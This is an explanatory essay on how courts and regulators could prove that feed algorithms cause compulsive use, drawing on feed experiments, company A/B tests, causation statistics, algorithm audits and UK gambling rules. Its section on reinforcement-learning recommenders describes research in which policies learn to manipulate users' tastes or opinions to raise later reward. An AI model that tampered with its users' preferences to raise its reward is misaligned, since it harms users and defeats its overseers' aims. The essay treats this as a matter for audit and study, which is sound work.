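The best-known experiment that swapped feed rankings took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues assigned consenting users to reverse-chronological feeds instead of the default rankings. These users spent substantially less time on both platforms. They also saw more untrustworthy content, and their political attitudes did not change significantly in three months.

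Milli and colleagues measured how users rated tweets, not how much they used Twitter. In February 2023 they collected, for 806 users, the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated all of them in random order. They liked the engagement-ranked tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked the political ones 0.18 standard deviations less. Milli and colleagues also assembled a third timeline from the tweets each user most wanted to see, which contained less anger. But nobody scrolled through that timeline, so the study cannot show whether it would have reduced use.

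Milli and colleagues cite internal Twitter tests in which the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. So people stayed longer even though they liked the tweets about as much. That may be a sign of overrun, but people would also stay longer if the ranking showed them more tweets worth reading.

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment that removed personalisation altogether. An Indian short-video platform showed randomly selected posts to 2 million users while 6 million kept the usual feed. Over a month, time on the platform fell by 35% but the number of posts viewed fell by only 14%, which suggests that people moved on from each post sooner. The fall in time is large, but it is weak evidence of compulsion because random posts are such a poor product.

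Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment in 2023 without X's cooperation, by paying American users to stay on either its chronological or its algorithmic feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, about 85% said they had mostly or always complied. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Among those who had been using the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological one lowered the index by 0.06, which was not statistically significant. Neither switch affected well-being.

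The political results were also lopsided, because people kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm. Compulsive use could persist in a similar way. If a feed instils a habit, removing the feed may not remove the habit, in which case an experiment that only switches the algorithm off would underestimate its effect. The engagement figures are weak evidence of this, since their margins of error overlap. A fairer test would randomise people when they first open an account.

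Researchers can also write their own rankings. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, built a browser extension for Facebook, Reddit and X that intercepted the 30 to 50 items a platform was about to display, sent them to the researchers' server and returned them reordered, with some posts added or removed. The study compared five alternative rankings with the default among 9,386 American adults over six months. On average, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Well-being did not change. The rankings were designed to reduce political hostility rather than use, so these small changes in time do not rule out that re-ranking could reduce compulsion. The extension also did not change feeds on phones, where people could still scroll the originals.

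Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, used a similar extension to hide toxic posts from some of 664 users for six weeks. Those users' clinical symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations on a combined index, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Another group had the same proportion of posts hidden at random and showed no such change, so the harm came from losing the toxic posts rather than from seeing fewer posts. Courts should want a control of this kind whenever an alternative policy removes content. The result also shows that a feed with fewer toxic posts may not be healthier for users.

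None of these experiments measured whether people had lost control of their use, and time spent is a poor substitute. Measuring compulsion directly would take more participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in disruption from 9% to 6%, an experiment needs roughly 1,200 people in each group if clinicians diagnose everybody correctly. It needs about 4,600 in each group if it uses a questionnaire that correctly identifies 80% of cases and 90% of non-cases. Stray and colleagues received 3,739 responses to their final survey, spread over six groups. Outside researchers will struggle to recruit enough people, but a large platform could do so easily.

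### The company's own experiments

Companies already run randomised experiments on their users, called A/B tests. A company gives one version of a feature to a random group and another version to the rest, and usually keeps whichever scores better on its chosen measures. These tests can be excellent evidence of causation because they are large, they use the real product on real phones, and the defendant designed them. American courts usually let a claimant use a company's records against it.

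A weakness of the company's own tests is that they mostly measure clicks, minutes and return visits. If the company keeps a record of who was in which group, a court or regulator could order it to send both groups a questionnaire about their control over their use, their sleep and how much they would prefer to use the system. Stray and colleagues put a survey question in people's feeds every week, so this is practical. Claimants should not be free to pick the worst few results out of thousands of tests, since some will look bad by chance, so an expert needs to see every test that measured the outcome in dispute.

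*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analysed a test on one of China's largest short-video platforms. Twenty-eight celebrities had recorded short clips telling viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the clips' ranking scores for a random 10% of users until one appeared in the feed. The study compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week and was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later.

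Luo and colleagues argue that people's responses to the celebrities gave the recommender new information about their tastes. Afterwards the feed contained more games, anime and celebrity clips, which fits that explanation. Only 18% of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others. Dividing the effect on the whole treated group by this difference in exposure gives an estimated 93% rise in late-night use among the people the campaign reached. That is a startling effect for one clip of under thirty seconds, and it needs replication. The study also leaves open whether the extra viewing made anyone worse off.

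Many tests are too short to detect such persistence, let alone a disorder that normally takes 12 months to diagnose. A long-run holdout group helps. The company keeps a small random share of users on an old version for months or years while everyone else gets the updates. Twitter did this when it introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, leaving 1% of users with the chronological one, and Ferenc Huszár and colleagues later used that group to study the amplification of politicians. A holdout also measures the combined effect of many updates. If 30 updates each raise time spent by 0.5%, the combined increase is about 16%.

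Some company tests prove little about a policy, as with TikTok's 60-minute screen-time prompt for teenagers. In 2024, faulty redactions in Kentucky's lawsuit against TikTok let reporters at Kentucky Public Radio and NPR read the company's internal figures. With the prompt, teenagers' average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, or 1.4%. This is good evidence that the prompt was a weak safeguard and that TikTok had reason to know it. But the prompt did not change the ranking, so the result cannot show what the ranking caused.

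### Spillovers and substitution

The simple comparison of averages assumes that one person's policy doesn't affect another person's outcome. Feeds violate this assumption because they learn from everyone. Luo and colleagues point out that treated users' behaviour could have altered the shared model and the popularity of certain clips, and so changed the control group's feeds. That would make the two groups more alike and the measured effect too small. Friends can have the same influence, since someone on a calmer feed still receives clips from classmates. Assigning whole schools or towns to a policy reduces this problem but requires many more people.

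Some effects appear only when a policy changes for everybody. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a modelling study, finds that a chronological feed makes online debate less segregated, an effect it detects only by studying the system as a whole. Creators may also respond differently when everyone's feed changes. In Kalra's experiment, only 1% of users saw random posts, so creators had no reason to change what they made. If every user had seen them, creators might have stopped making videos designed to suit the algorithm. An experiment on individual users therefore suits a claimant who asks what would have happened to her on a different feed better than it suits a regulator who wants to change the feed for everyone.

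Users can also move their time to another app. In a survey that followed Kalra's experiment, the users who had seen the most toxic content beforehand, and who cut their viewing most, reported spending more time on other platforms. If a teenager replaces an hour on one app with an hour on a rival, the policy has a large effect on her use of the first app but none on her sleep. An experiment should measure sleep and total phone use as well as use of the audited app.

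This gives companies with similar feeds an awkward defence. Each could show that changing its own policy would not have helped, because users would have gone to the others. They could all be right even if the feeds together deprived the teenager of two hours of sleep. Tort law has long dealt with two fires that merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, and it generally doesn't excuse whoever started one of them. An experimenter can measure the joint effect by changing several apps at once, as Stray and colleagues did.

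### Experimenting on minors

The laws in the United States mostly protect minors, but the studies by Stray and colleagues and by Milli and colleagues enrolled only adults. Giving children a feed because researchers suspect it harms them would be hard to defend. Leaving some children on the feed they already have and moving others to a milder one is easier to justify, if parents and children consent and there is a rule for stopping early if either group gets worse. Researchers also have to monitor the children on the milder feed, given what happened when Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts.

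Companies that run A/B tests on teenagers' accounts already experiment on minors, usually with no consent beyond the terms of service. Kalra relied on the same kind of consent. It seems odd to allow such tests for raising watch time but object to them for finding out whether watch time is doing harm. If a new law requires a company to change its feed for all minors, the company could also switch their accounts in random order over a few months, so that researchers could compare minors who had switched with those still waiting. Every child would get the new feed, and none would get a worse one than before for the sake of the research.

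### From the population to one person

Suppose a sound experiment finds disruption in 9% of people under the audited policy and 6% under the comparison policy. With 1,000 people in each group, that is 90 cases compared with 60.

$$\text{relative risk} = \frac{0.09}{0.06} = 1.5$$

$$\text{attributable fraction} = \frac{0.09-0.06}{0.09} = \frac{\text{relative risk}-1}{\text{relative risk}} = \frac{1}{3}$$

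If the difference is too large to be due to chance, the experiment has shown that the policy causes disruption in some people. Among ten million users like those in the experiment, the policy would lead to 300,000 more cases than the comparison policy. A regulator might need no further proof of causation. But if one of the 90 people sues, and the court knows nothing else about her, the usual estimate is a one-in-three chance that the policy caused her disruption, which falls short of the balance of probabilities.

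The attributable fraction exceeds one half only when the relative risk exceeds 2, so some American courts have required evidence that a product at least doubled the risk. When *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* returned to the Ninth Circuit in 1995, the court rejected claims that a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects, partly because the experts could not show that the drug more than doubled the frequency of such defects. The New Jersey Supreme Court had declined to treat 2 as a strict threshold in *Landrigan v. Celotex* (1992), a case about asbestos and colon cancer in which the relative risk was about 1.5.

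The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have criticised the doubling rule since the 1980s. One of their objections is that the attributable fraction need not equal the probability of causation. An experiment measures only the net effect, and a policy might harm some people while protecting others. For example, a lonely teenager might find friends through a personalised feed and scroll less compulsively than she would have on a duller one. The table gives two populations that would produce identical experimental results.

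| Share of users | Policy protects nobody | Policy protects 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupted under either policy | 6% | 4% |
| Disrupted only under the audited policy | 3% | 5% |
| Disrupted only under the comparison policy | 0% | 2% |
| **Total disrupted under the audited policy** | **9%** | **9%** |
| **Total disrupted under the comparison policy** | **6%** | **6%** |
| **Share of audited-policy cases that the policy caused** | **33%** | **56%** |

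One third is therefore the minimum. A relative risk above 2 is enough to make causation more likely than not for an average case, but a lower one doesn't make causation unlikely. A defendant can fairly reply that the claimant has the burden of proof and doesn't meet it by showing a probability somewhere between 33% and 100%, so she needs evidence about herself.

An experiment can also miss some of the people whom the policy affected. Suppose a girl would have developed compulsive use at 17 on any feed, but the audited policy brought it on at 14. An experiment that only counts cases at 18 would miss this effect, because she would be a case either way. It would also miss the effect on someone whose mild problem became severe because of the policy.

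The average can also hide people for whom the risk more than doubled. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 users were already depressed or sleeping badly, and the other 800 were not:

| | Cases under the audited policy | Cases under the comparison policy | Relative risk | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **800 without earlier problems** | 40 | 16 | 2.5 | 60% |
| **200 with earlier problems** | 50 | 44 | 1.14 | 12% |
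| **All 1,000** | 90 | 60 | 1.5 | 33% |

A claimant without earlier problems could meet the standard even though the overall figure suggests otherwise, while the depressed, sleepless teenager would have a weaker case than that figure suggests. Experts should name such subgroups before they see the data, because if they divide a sample often enough, they will find a doubling in some subgroup by chance.

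Measurement error makes the rule even harder to satisfy. With the questionnaire described earlier, true rates of 9% and 6% would appear as 16.3% and 14.2%. The measured relative risk would be 1.15 instead of 1.5, and the attributable fraction 13% instead of 33%. A court that requires a doubling of risk should at least ask for figures corrected for these errors.

The rule is also a poor deterrent. At a relative risk of 1.9, a company might pay nobody, and at 2.1 it might pay everyone, including the many people who would have had the problem anyway. Paying each claimant in proportion to the probability of causation would avoid this jump, but American courts seldom do that for injuries of this kind.

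A claimant could add an experiment on herself. The company would switch her feed between the two policies every few weeks, in random order and without telling her which she had. She would record how much she wanted to use the feed, and her phone would record her actual use and sleep. A consistent difference between the policies would be far better evidence about her than any population average. A null result would be harder to interpret, because the feed might already have formed a habit that could persist under either policy.

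## What can an audit of the policy itself show?

An experiment on users takes months, and some of the people in it may come to harm before it ends. An auditor can examine the policy sooner, by checking what behaviour the company rewards, what information the policy receives and how its recommendations change when a user's behaviour does. Such an audit can show that encouraging compulsive use increases the policy's reward, or that the policy makes the app harder to leave for people who are trying to. It cannot show how many people use the app compulsively, because that depends on the people as well as on what the policy recommends.

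### Why a policy can gain by changing its users

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over a series of decisions. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, describe how its parts apply to a media recommender. The state is what the system has recorded about the user, such as recent clicks. An action is a recommendation. The reward is a number based on what the user then does. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the horizon, and the policy maximises

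$$R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma=0$, only the next reward counts. With $\gamma$ close to 1, next month's viewing counts almost as much as tonight's.

Suppose that a girl watches 10 minutes a night of clips that match her present tastes. The app could instead start her on a serial drama, which she would watch for 8 minutes on the first night, before she knows the characters, and for 15 minutes every night after that. A policy that counts only tonight chooses the matching clips. With $\gamma=0.9$ per night, the totals are

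$$\text{matching clips} = \frac{10}{1-0.9} = 100 \qquad \text{serial} = 8 + \frac{0.9\times15}{1-0.9} = 143$$

The serial has the higher total whenever $\gamma$ exceeds $2/7$. A one-step policy gains only by matching the tastes she already has, whereas a long-horizon policy can also gain by giving her new ones. But the totals would be the same whether she loves the story or resents the cliffhangers. A long horizon is therefore a reason to investigate a policy, not proof that it does harm.

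Kasirzadeh and Evans use "user tampering" to mean a policy's manipulation of people's opinions or preferences to increase its later rewards. They call tampering "learnable" if recommendations can change a user's interests in a way that raises those rewards. A policy "exploits" tampering if, in some state, it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations never changed anyone's interests.

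One experiment tested this on simulated readers of political news, who became more partisan whenever the system recommended an article from the opposing side. The system made 30 recommendations per reader and used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. With partisan readers, it used roughly the first quarter of its recommendations to identify their side. It then recommended mostly opposing articles, which they seldom clicked. In the second half, it recommended articles from their own side, and they now clicked more often.

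This routine earned about the same reward as a crude rule that recommended sources at random for the first third of the time and then kept recommending whichever had done best. If the same were true of a real feed, a company would lose almost nothing by giving up the manipulation, and a claimant could point to a workable alternative. The simulation can't establish that, because Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarisation into their simulated readers.

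Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose tastes drift towards what they expect a feed to offer. They scored the items users chose in three ways: by the users' tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

| Policy | Score by current tastes (engagement) | Score by initial tastes | Score by tastes under random recommendations |
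|---|---|---|---|
| **One-step** | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| **Long-horizon** | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| **Long-horizon, penalised for shifting tastes** | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon policy got the most engagement by leading users to items they would not have valued with their original tastes. The one-step policy also shifted tastes, though less. The penalised policy got 30% less engagement than the long-horizon policy but only 8% less than the one-step policy, so it might be a workable alternative.

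These scores need careful interpretation because they would also count a harmless change, such as a teenager's new love of chess, as evidence against the feed. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate.

### Inspecting the reward, the inputs and the horizon

An auditor can start with the reward. In 2021 The New York Times described an internal TikTok document that gave a simplified scoring rule for videos:

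$$\text{score} = P_{\text{like}}V_{\text{like}} + P_{\text{comment}}V_{\text{comment}} + E_{\text{playtime}}V_{\text{playtime}} + P_{\text{play}}V_{\text{play}}$$

Each $P$ is the predicted chance of an action, $E$ is the expected playing time, and each $V$ is a weight the company sets.

A signal with a small weight can add more to a clip's score than one with a large weight. Suppose that a like has a weight of 10 and each second of playing time has a weight of 0.1. A clip with a 5% chance of a like and an expected playing time of 30 seconds gets 0.5 points for the like and 3 for the time. A better check than comparing weights is to reduce the weight on playing time, rerank the clips that were available to real users, and see which ones drop.

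An auditor should also check what lowers a clip's score. When Twitter published its ranking code in 2023, the weights included 0.5 for a predicted like, −74 for a predicted negative reaction such as muting the author, and −369 for a predicted report. A company could subtract points for clips that keep people watching past their own limits. If the reward contains no such term, training will not directly steer the policy away from those clips.

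The inputs matter because a policy can treat struggling users differently only if its data contains some sign that they are struggling. Possible signs include the hour of night, a dismissed break reminder or a reinstalled app. Removing the hour from the inputs may achieve little, since the policy can often infer it from the times of recent views. Using the hour is also not necessarily a sign of bad intent, because a feed needs some way to detect that it is 2 a.m. in order to encourage users less to keep watching then.

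Kasirzadeh and Evans describe two students, Alice and Bob, who click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicks because his friends are in the photographs. The system can't distinguish between them because their records are identical. The same could be true of two teenagers who watch until 2 a.m., one happily and the other after trying and failing to stop. An auditor with internal access can add three dismissed break reminders to a copy of a real user's record, leave the rest unchanged, and compare the system's rankings for the original and the copy.

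A company may reply that its policy optimises only for the next clip. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows why an auditor should check this. In the paper's test, a program repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round, so a program that optimises only for the current round should never cooperate.

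Ordinary learning programs passed this test, but many failed when the researchers trained a large group in parallel and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Programs that happened to cooperate survived because they earned more over time, even though nobody had changed the reward. One-step Q-learning sometimes failed even without this selection, cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. In a toy news recommender, the selection process made simulated users' interests change faster and further.

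Companies also select among trained policies. If a company trains each version to predict watch time on the next clip, but launches whichever version brings the most users back after a month, it is selecting for long-run effects that the training was not designed to produce. An auditor therefore needs the company's launch criteria as well as its training code.

Even then, an incentive to induce compulsive use doesn't prove that the system induces it. Krueger and colleagues point out that a system may fail to act on an incentive because it lacks the data or capacity, or by chance.

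### Does the feed become harder to leave when someone tries to?

An auditor can test this directly with sock puppets, which are automated accounts that researchers control. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) cloned such accounts on TikTok by recording what one account sent to TikTok's servers as it watched videos, then sending equivalent data from new accounts that had watched nothing. Four clones of an account that had watched cooking videos received about as many cooking videos as the original, and far more than fresh accounts did.

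Researchers used cloned TikTok accounts to study whether people can get rid of a topic. In one test, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped it and 4.75% for accounts that marked it "Not Interested". TikTok puts that option in the share menu or behind a long press. The main study ran 15 times, five each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. In all five cooking runs, four of the five fitness runs and two of the five betting runs, accounts that resumed watching a topic after skipping it received significantly more of it than accounts that kept skipping it.

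Kaplan and colleagues call this "relapse", which makes it sound worse than it is. The accounts had gone back to watching the topic, and a feed that follows its users' behaviour should then show them more of it. Comparing them with new accounts that start watching the same topic would be more telling. If the topic fills the old accounts' feeds faster, the policy is still acting on an interest that the user had tried to drop.

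The study also concerns topics, whereas someone with compulsive use may want to leave the app altogether. An auditor could adapt the method to test that:

1. Build the viewing history of a heavy user and clone it into 100 pairs of accounts.
2. In each pair, pick one account at random to show signs of wanting to leave. It sets a daily limit, mutes notifications and opens the page for deleting an account. Its twin changes the same number of unrelated settings. Both follow the same rule for watching clips.
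3. Request the next 200 recommendations for every account without playing them, because playing them would give the policy new information. Record any notifications as well.
4. Have volunteers set time limits in advance and watch the clips. Score each clip by how often people overrun their limit after seeing it, without telling the scorers which account received it.
5. Compare the average scores within each pair.

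Suppose the account trying to leave gets the more gripping clips in 65 of the 100 pairs. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, only about 4 times in 1,000. The scores in step 4 must measure overrun, not watch time. The auditor should repeat the test on a feed that ignores personal data. The twins should receive equally gripping clips there, and if they don't, the test is flawed.

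A clear difference would be strong evidence that the policy makes the app harder to leave for people who show signs of leaving, whether or not anyone intended it. The company might say that the policy was only trying new material on a dissatisfied user, but that would explain why the clips were different, not why they were more gripping. Finding no difference would not prove the policy harmless, because its feed might be equally hard for everyone to leave.

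### What each kind of audit can establish

Sock puppets let an auditor control behaviour, but they cannot lose sleep or lose control of their use. The platform may also treat them differently from people. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) requested the data that TikTok held on their automated accounts and found that the recommender may have ignored the accounts' likes and follows in some scenarios. An auditor could then wrongly conclude that the policy does not respond when people like posts or follow accounts.

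*Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) trained 25 accounts on left-leaning or right-leaning videos, checked that TikTok's recommendations reflected those leanings, and excluded accounts that still failed this check after retraining. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube conducted from Kyrgyzstan, used each account only once so that one run couldn't influence the next.

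Automated accounts also need a way to decide what to watch. Kaplan and colleagues used a language model, which missed about a fifth of cooking videos when checked against human judgments. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) gave its model each video's transcript and on-screen text as well as the description, which should reduce such errors.

Donated data show what real people watched, but few people donate. Only 430 of the 1,590 people whom Yang and colleagues surveyed signed up to do so. Of those, 203 never came back, 48 had too short a history and 32 sent files in the wrong format. TikTok supplied at most 180 days of viewing history, so donated files may not reach back to when a problem began.

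Public records can reach back further. Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, used Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 to study whether it had become harder for users to change their preferences. He used a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, which Rakova and Chowdhury had proposed in 2019. For each period $t$ and category of book, the measure adds up the user's ratings $r_j$, weighted by how well each book fits the category, $m_j$:

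$$c_t = \sum_j m_j r_j$$

A user's interest counts as unusually high or low when $c_t$ is more than two standard deviations from its recent average. Barrier-to-Exit is the sum of the $c_t$ values between an unusually high one and the next unusually low one. A large total means the user rated many books in the category before their interest visibly fell.

Among about 50,000 users, the measure grew by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over the whole period. Rystrøm says this is no "smoking gun", partly because ratings are only a small part of what Amazon's recommender uses. A more basic problem for proving compulsion is that the measure leaves out anyone whose interest never fell. It also tracks interest in a type of book, and someone can lose interest in thrillers without using Amazon less.

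An auditor can use simulated users to try out policies that would be unethical to test on people, but the simulated users' behaviour depends on what the programmer assumed. Bolis, Livella and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Benefits and Risks*, modelled users who combine habit with planning, and ran 900 simulations for each setting. More planning led to fewer "addicted" users, and hiding the healthy state from users led to many more. But the study counts any user who fails to follow the best available strategy as addicted, even if the user has simply never found that strategy.

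Training the simulated users on records of behaviour is an improvement. When Carroll and colleagues did this, their model ranked the long-horizon policies correctly but overestimated the harmful one, giving it a combined score of 8.91 when the true score was 6.33. Such a model could help a regulator compare policies, but it would be a poor basis for calculating damages.

Internal access gives the most direct evidence about the policy. Sharma and colleagues measured how far users could change their own recommendations by changing their ratings. Auditors who could examine the model's internal calculations found more ways for users to do so than auditors who could only submit inputs and observe outputs. An auditor without internal access might therefore underestimate how much control users have.

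| Method | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| **Sock-puppet accounts** | How the live policy responds to chosen behaviour | Whether real people behave that way or lose control |
| **Donated data** | What real people were shown and did | What they would have done under another policy |
| **Simulated users** | Whether a training method could produce a harmful policy under stated assumptions | Whether those assumptions hold for real people |
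| **Internal access** | The reward, inputs and launch criteria, and how any stored version ranks clips | The effect on people, unless it includes the company's experiments |

### How an auditor can get access

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives regulators and researchers access to data from the largest platforms. The European Commission, or the regulator in the country where a platform is based, can demand the data it needs to check compliance. Either can also require the platform to explain the design, logic and testing of its recommender. Researchers can apply to the national regulator for data to study systemic risks in the EU. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure.

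Detailed rules that took effect in October 2025 give examples of what researchers can request, including data used to personalise recommendations and A/B test results. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger its security or trade secrets. This route suits studying the reward or past experiments, but it exists for research on systemic risk, not to help individual claimants.

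The Act also requires these platforms to commission an independent audit every year. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) suggests that outside researchers can use sock-puppet accounts and volunteers to check the audit reports.

In American lawsuits, discovery lets each side demand non-privileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the case. This can include training code, launch decisions and internal research. Judges often protect source code by allowing only named experts to read it. Discovery mostly covers material that already exists, so a claimant will probably find it easier to get the results of an old experiment than an order to run a new one.

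Before anyone sues, the Federal Trade Commission and many state attorneys general can demand documents and answers during an investigation, and the European Commission can order a platform to provide access to its algorithms. The findings may stay confidential for years, which makes them less useful to other claimants.

### Which version of the policy?

A company that retrains its policy every day will produce about 730 versions in two years. A teenager's compulsive use may have developed under hundreds of them, and an auditor who tests the current version may be testing one that the teenager never used.

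Mosnar and colleagues repeated earlier audits of TikTok more than three and a half years after the first of them. The earlier audits found that following an account influenced recommendations most, but in early 2025 watching a video had the strongest effect. They also found that the choice of measure could completely change the results, so some of the difference may come from the method. Repeating the audits took about nine person-months, and few claimants could afford to do that for every year of their use. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026), an audit of TikTok's mental health recommendations, sensibly limits its conclusions to the conditions and time of the audit.

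Companies could solve much of this problem by labelling each recommendation with the policy version that made it and storing regular copies of the policy with its reward weights, inputs and launch criteria. American companies must already preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and courts can penalise them for losing it. A claimant should therefore ask for these records by name at the start, since a general request for documents may not stop engineers from overwriting an old model.

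If some versions are missing, the auditor can test the stored versions from before and after the gap. If both give more gripping clips to accounts that try to leave, and the company kept the same reward, inputs and launch criteria throughout, the missing versions probably did the same. If the company changed the reward during the gap, the inference is much weaker, and the auditor should say which months the evidence does not cover.

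## What do gambling regulators measure and require?

Gambling regulators can usually tell which version of a game someone played, because companies may not change games freely. In Victoria, Australia, a slot machine game loses its approval if anyone changes it, and venues cannot offer the new version until the regulator approves it. Regulators also accept that some customers will gamble compulsively, which is a diagnosable condition, and they restrict games without proving that a particular game caused a particular person's compulsive gambling. Britain's Gambling Commission limits how companies design games and requires them to look for customers in trouble and send games to laboratories for testing.

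### Limits on how a game plays

The Gambling Commission's *RTS 14*, part of its technical standards for online gambling, aims to "minimise the likelihood" that products exploit or encourage problem gambling. Together with related rules, it sets these limits:

- **Speed.** At least 2.5 seconds must pass between the start of one slot game and the next, and 5 seconds for other casino games such as roulette. Games may not offer "turbo" or "slam stop" buttons that bring the result forward.
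- **Continuous play.** The player must press the button again for every game. The Commission banned autoplay on slots in 2021, and the Gambling Commission's *Updates to RTS effective 17 January 2025* extended the ban to other casino games.
- **Losses that look like wins.** Someone who bets £1 across 20 lines may win 20p on one of them and hear a jingle, despite having lost 80p. A game may no longer celebrate a return that is no bigger than the stake.
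- **Stakes.** The maximum for an online slot game has been £5 since 9 April 2025, and £2 for customers aged 18 to 24 since 21 May 2025, according to the Gambling Commission's *Online slots stake limit guidance*.

The standard also bans products that "actively encourage" customers to chase their losses, raise their stakes or continue after indicating that they want to stop. A feature breaks this rule if it could reasonably be expected to make such behaviour more likely, so the Commission does not have to prove what the designer intended or that anyone came to harm. One example in the standard is offering a free game to a customer who has chosen to leave. A feed that responded to a user's new daily limit by showing more gripping clips would be doing much the same, and an auditor could detect this by comparing paired automated accounts.

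Psychologists had tested some of these features before the Commission restricted them. In 2010 Mike Dixon and colleagues measured how much novice players sweated while using a slot machine. Losses disguised as wins produced about the same response as real wins, and a larger response than ordinary losses. In a later experiment by Dixon's group, players recognised these outcomes as losses more often when the machine played a negative sound instead of a jingle. Philip Newall and colleagues found in 2022 that limiting the speed of online roulette reduced how much people gambled on it. These experiments measured arousal, mistaken beliefs and spending over a short period. None showed that slower or quieter games lead to fewer cases of gambling disorder, and the Commission restricted the features without such proof.

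The stake limits depended even more on judgment, since no experiment had found that gambling becomes compulsive at £5 a spin. DCMS's *Government response to consultation* shows that the culture department had considered limits from £2 to £15.

Evaluations since then have been inconclusive. The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* compared slot sessions in the six months before and after the 2021 rules. The share lasting over an hour fell from 7.8% to 6.9%, while "binge gambling" stayed stable, according to a summary by the law firm Wiggin. The comparison had no control group, and Britain was coming out of pandemic restrictions at the time. The Commission also notes that many people already played more slowly than the new limit allowed, so the average may understate the effect on the fastest players.

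The figures since the stake limits took effect are no clearer. Focus Gaming News' *New UK data shows record online slots yield* reports that 4.6% of slot sessions lasted over an hour in July to September 2025, down from 6% a year earlier, but some operators had changed how they measured sessions. Slots yield, the amount customers lose after winnings are paid out, reached a record in the same quarter. Tupikova's *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn* (2026) reports that online casino yield rose 14.8% to £5.7 billion in 2025/26, though it might have risen faster without the limits. Comparing customers aged 24 and 25 would be more informative, since they are similar people with different maximum stakes. The Gambling Commission says an independent evaluation is due to deliver its first findings on the stake limits by the end of 2026.

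The Commission is now extending its approach to machines in physical venues. Tupikova (2026), in *Gambling Commission Sets Limits for New Gaming Machines From June 2027*, reports that new machines of the main commercial type must offer time and loss limits from that date and show players their overall wins or losses. Evans (2026), in *Personal limits to be mandatory in new gaming machine standards*, adds that staff will receive real-time alerts. Existing machines are exempt, which could leave the old designs in use for years. If a rule for feeds included the same exemption, it would have to specify whether a retrained recommendation policy counts as new.

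### Duties to notice harm

The Commission's licence conditions also require online operators to watch for markers of harm, which are behavioural signs in a customer's account. Operators must consider how much and how customers spend, how long they gamble, what they tell staff, and how they use tools such as deposit limits. If the signs are strong, the operator must act automatically and stop sending the customer marketing and new bonuses. It must also check whether its interventions work.

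The Commission can prove a breach of these duties largely from the operator's own records. In August 2022 it announced that Entain, the owner of Ladbrokes and Coral, would pay £17 million for failures in protecting customers and preventing money laundering. One customer had deposited £230,845 over 18 months and spent long periods gambling online overnight, but Entain's only interaction with them was one online chat. The account history and contact log showed that Entain had done little about behaviour it could have noticed. The Commission did not have to prove that the customer had gambling disorder, or that Entain's games had caused it.

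Many operators use algorithms to find customers who may be problem gamblers. In 2023 William Spencer Murch and colleagues reported a test on about 9,000 customers of Quebec's state-run gambling site, who had answered a standard questionnaire on problem gambling. Models trained on account data achieved an area under the curve between 0.82 and 0.85. The area under the curve is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen problem gambler a higher risk score than a randomly chosen other customer, so random guessing would score 0.5.

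A model with a score of 0.84 is less reliable for deciding individual cases than the score suggests, because false alarms can outnumber correct flags when a condition is uncommon, as they do with questionnaires. Such a model might, for example, catch 76% of problem gamblers and correctly clear 76% of everyone else. If 5% of customers were problem gamblers, only one flagged customer in seven would be a problem gambler. This is acceptable if a flag leads to a message or a phone call, but a court could not treat the flag as proof of compulsion. The models are also trained on questionnaire answers, so they reproduce the questionnaire's errors.

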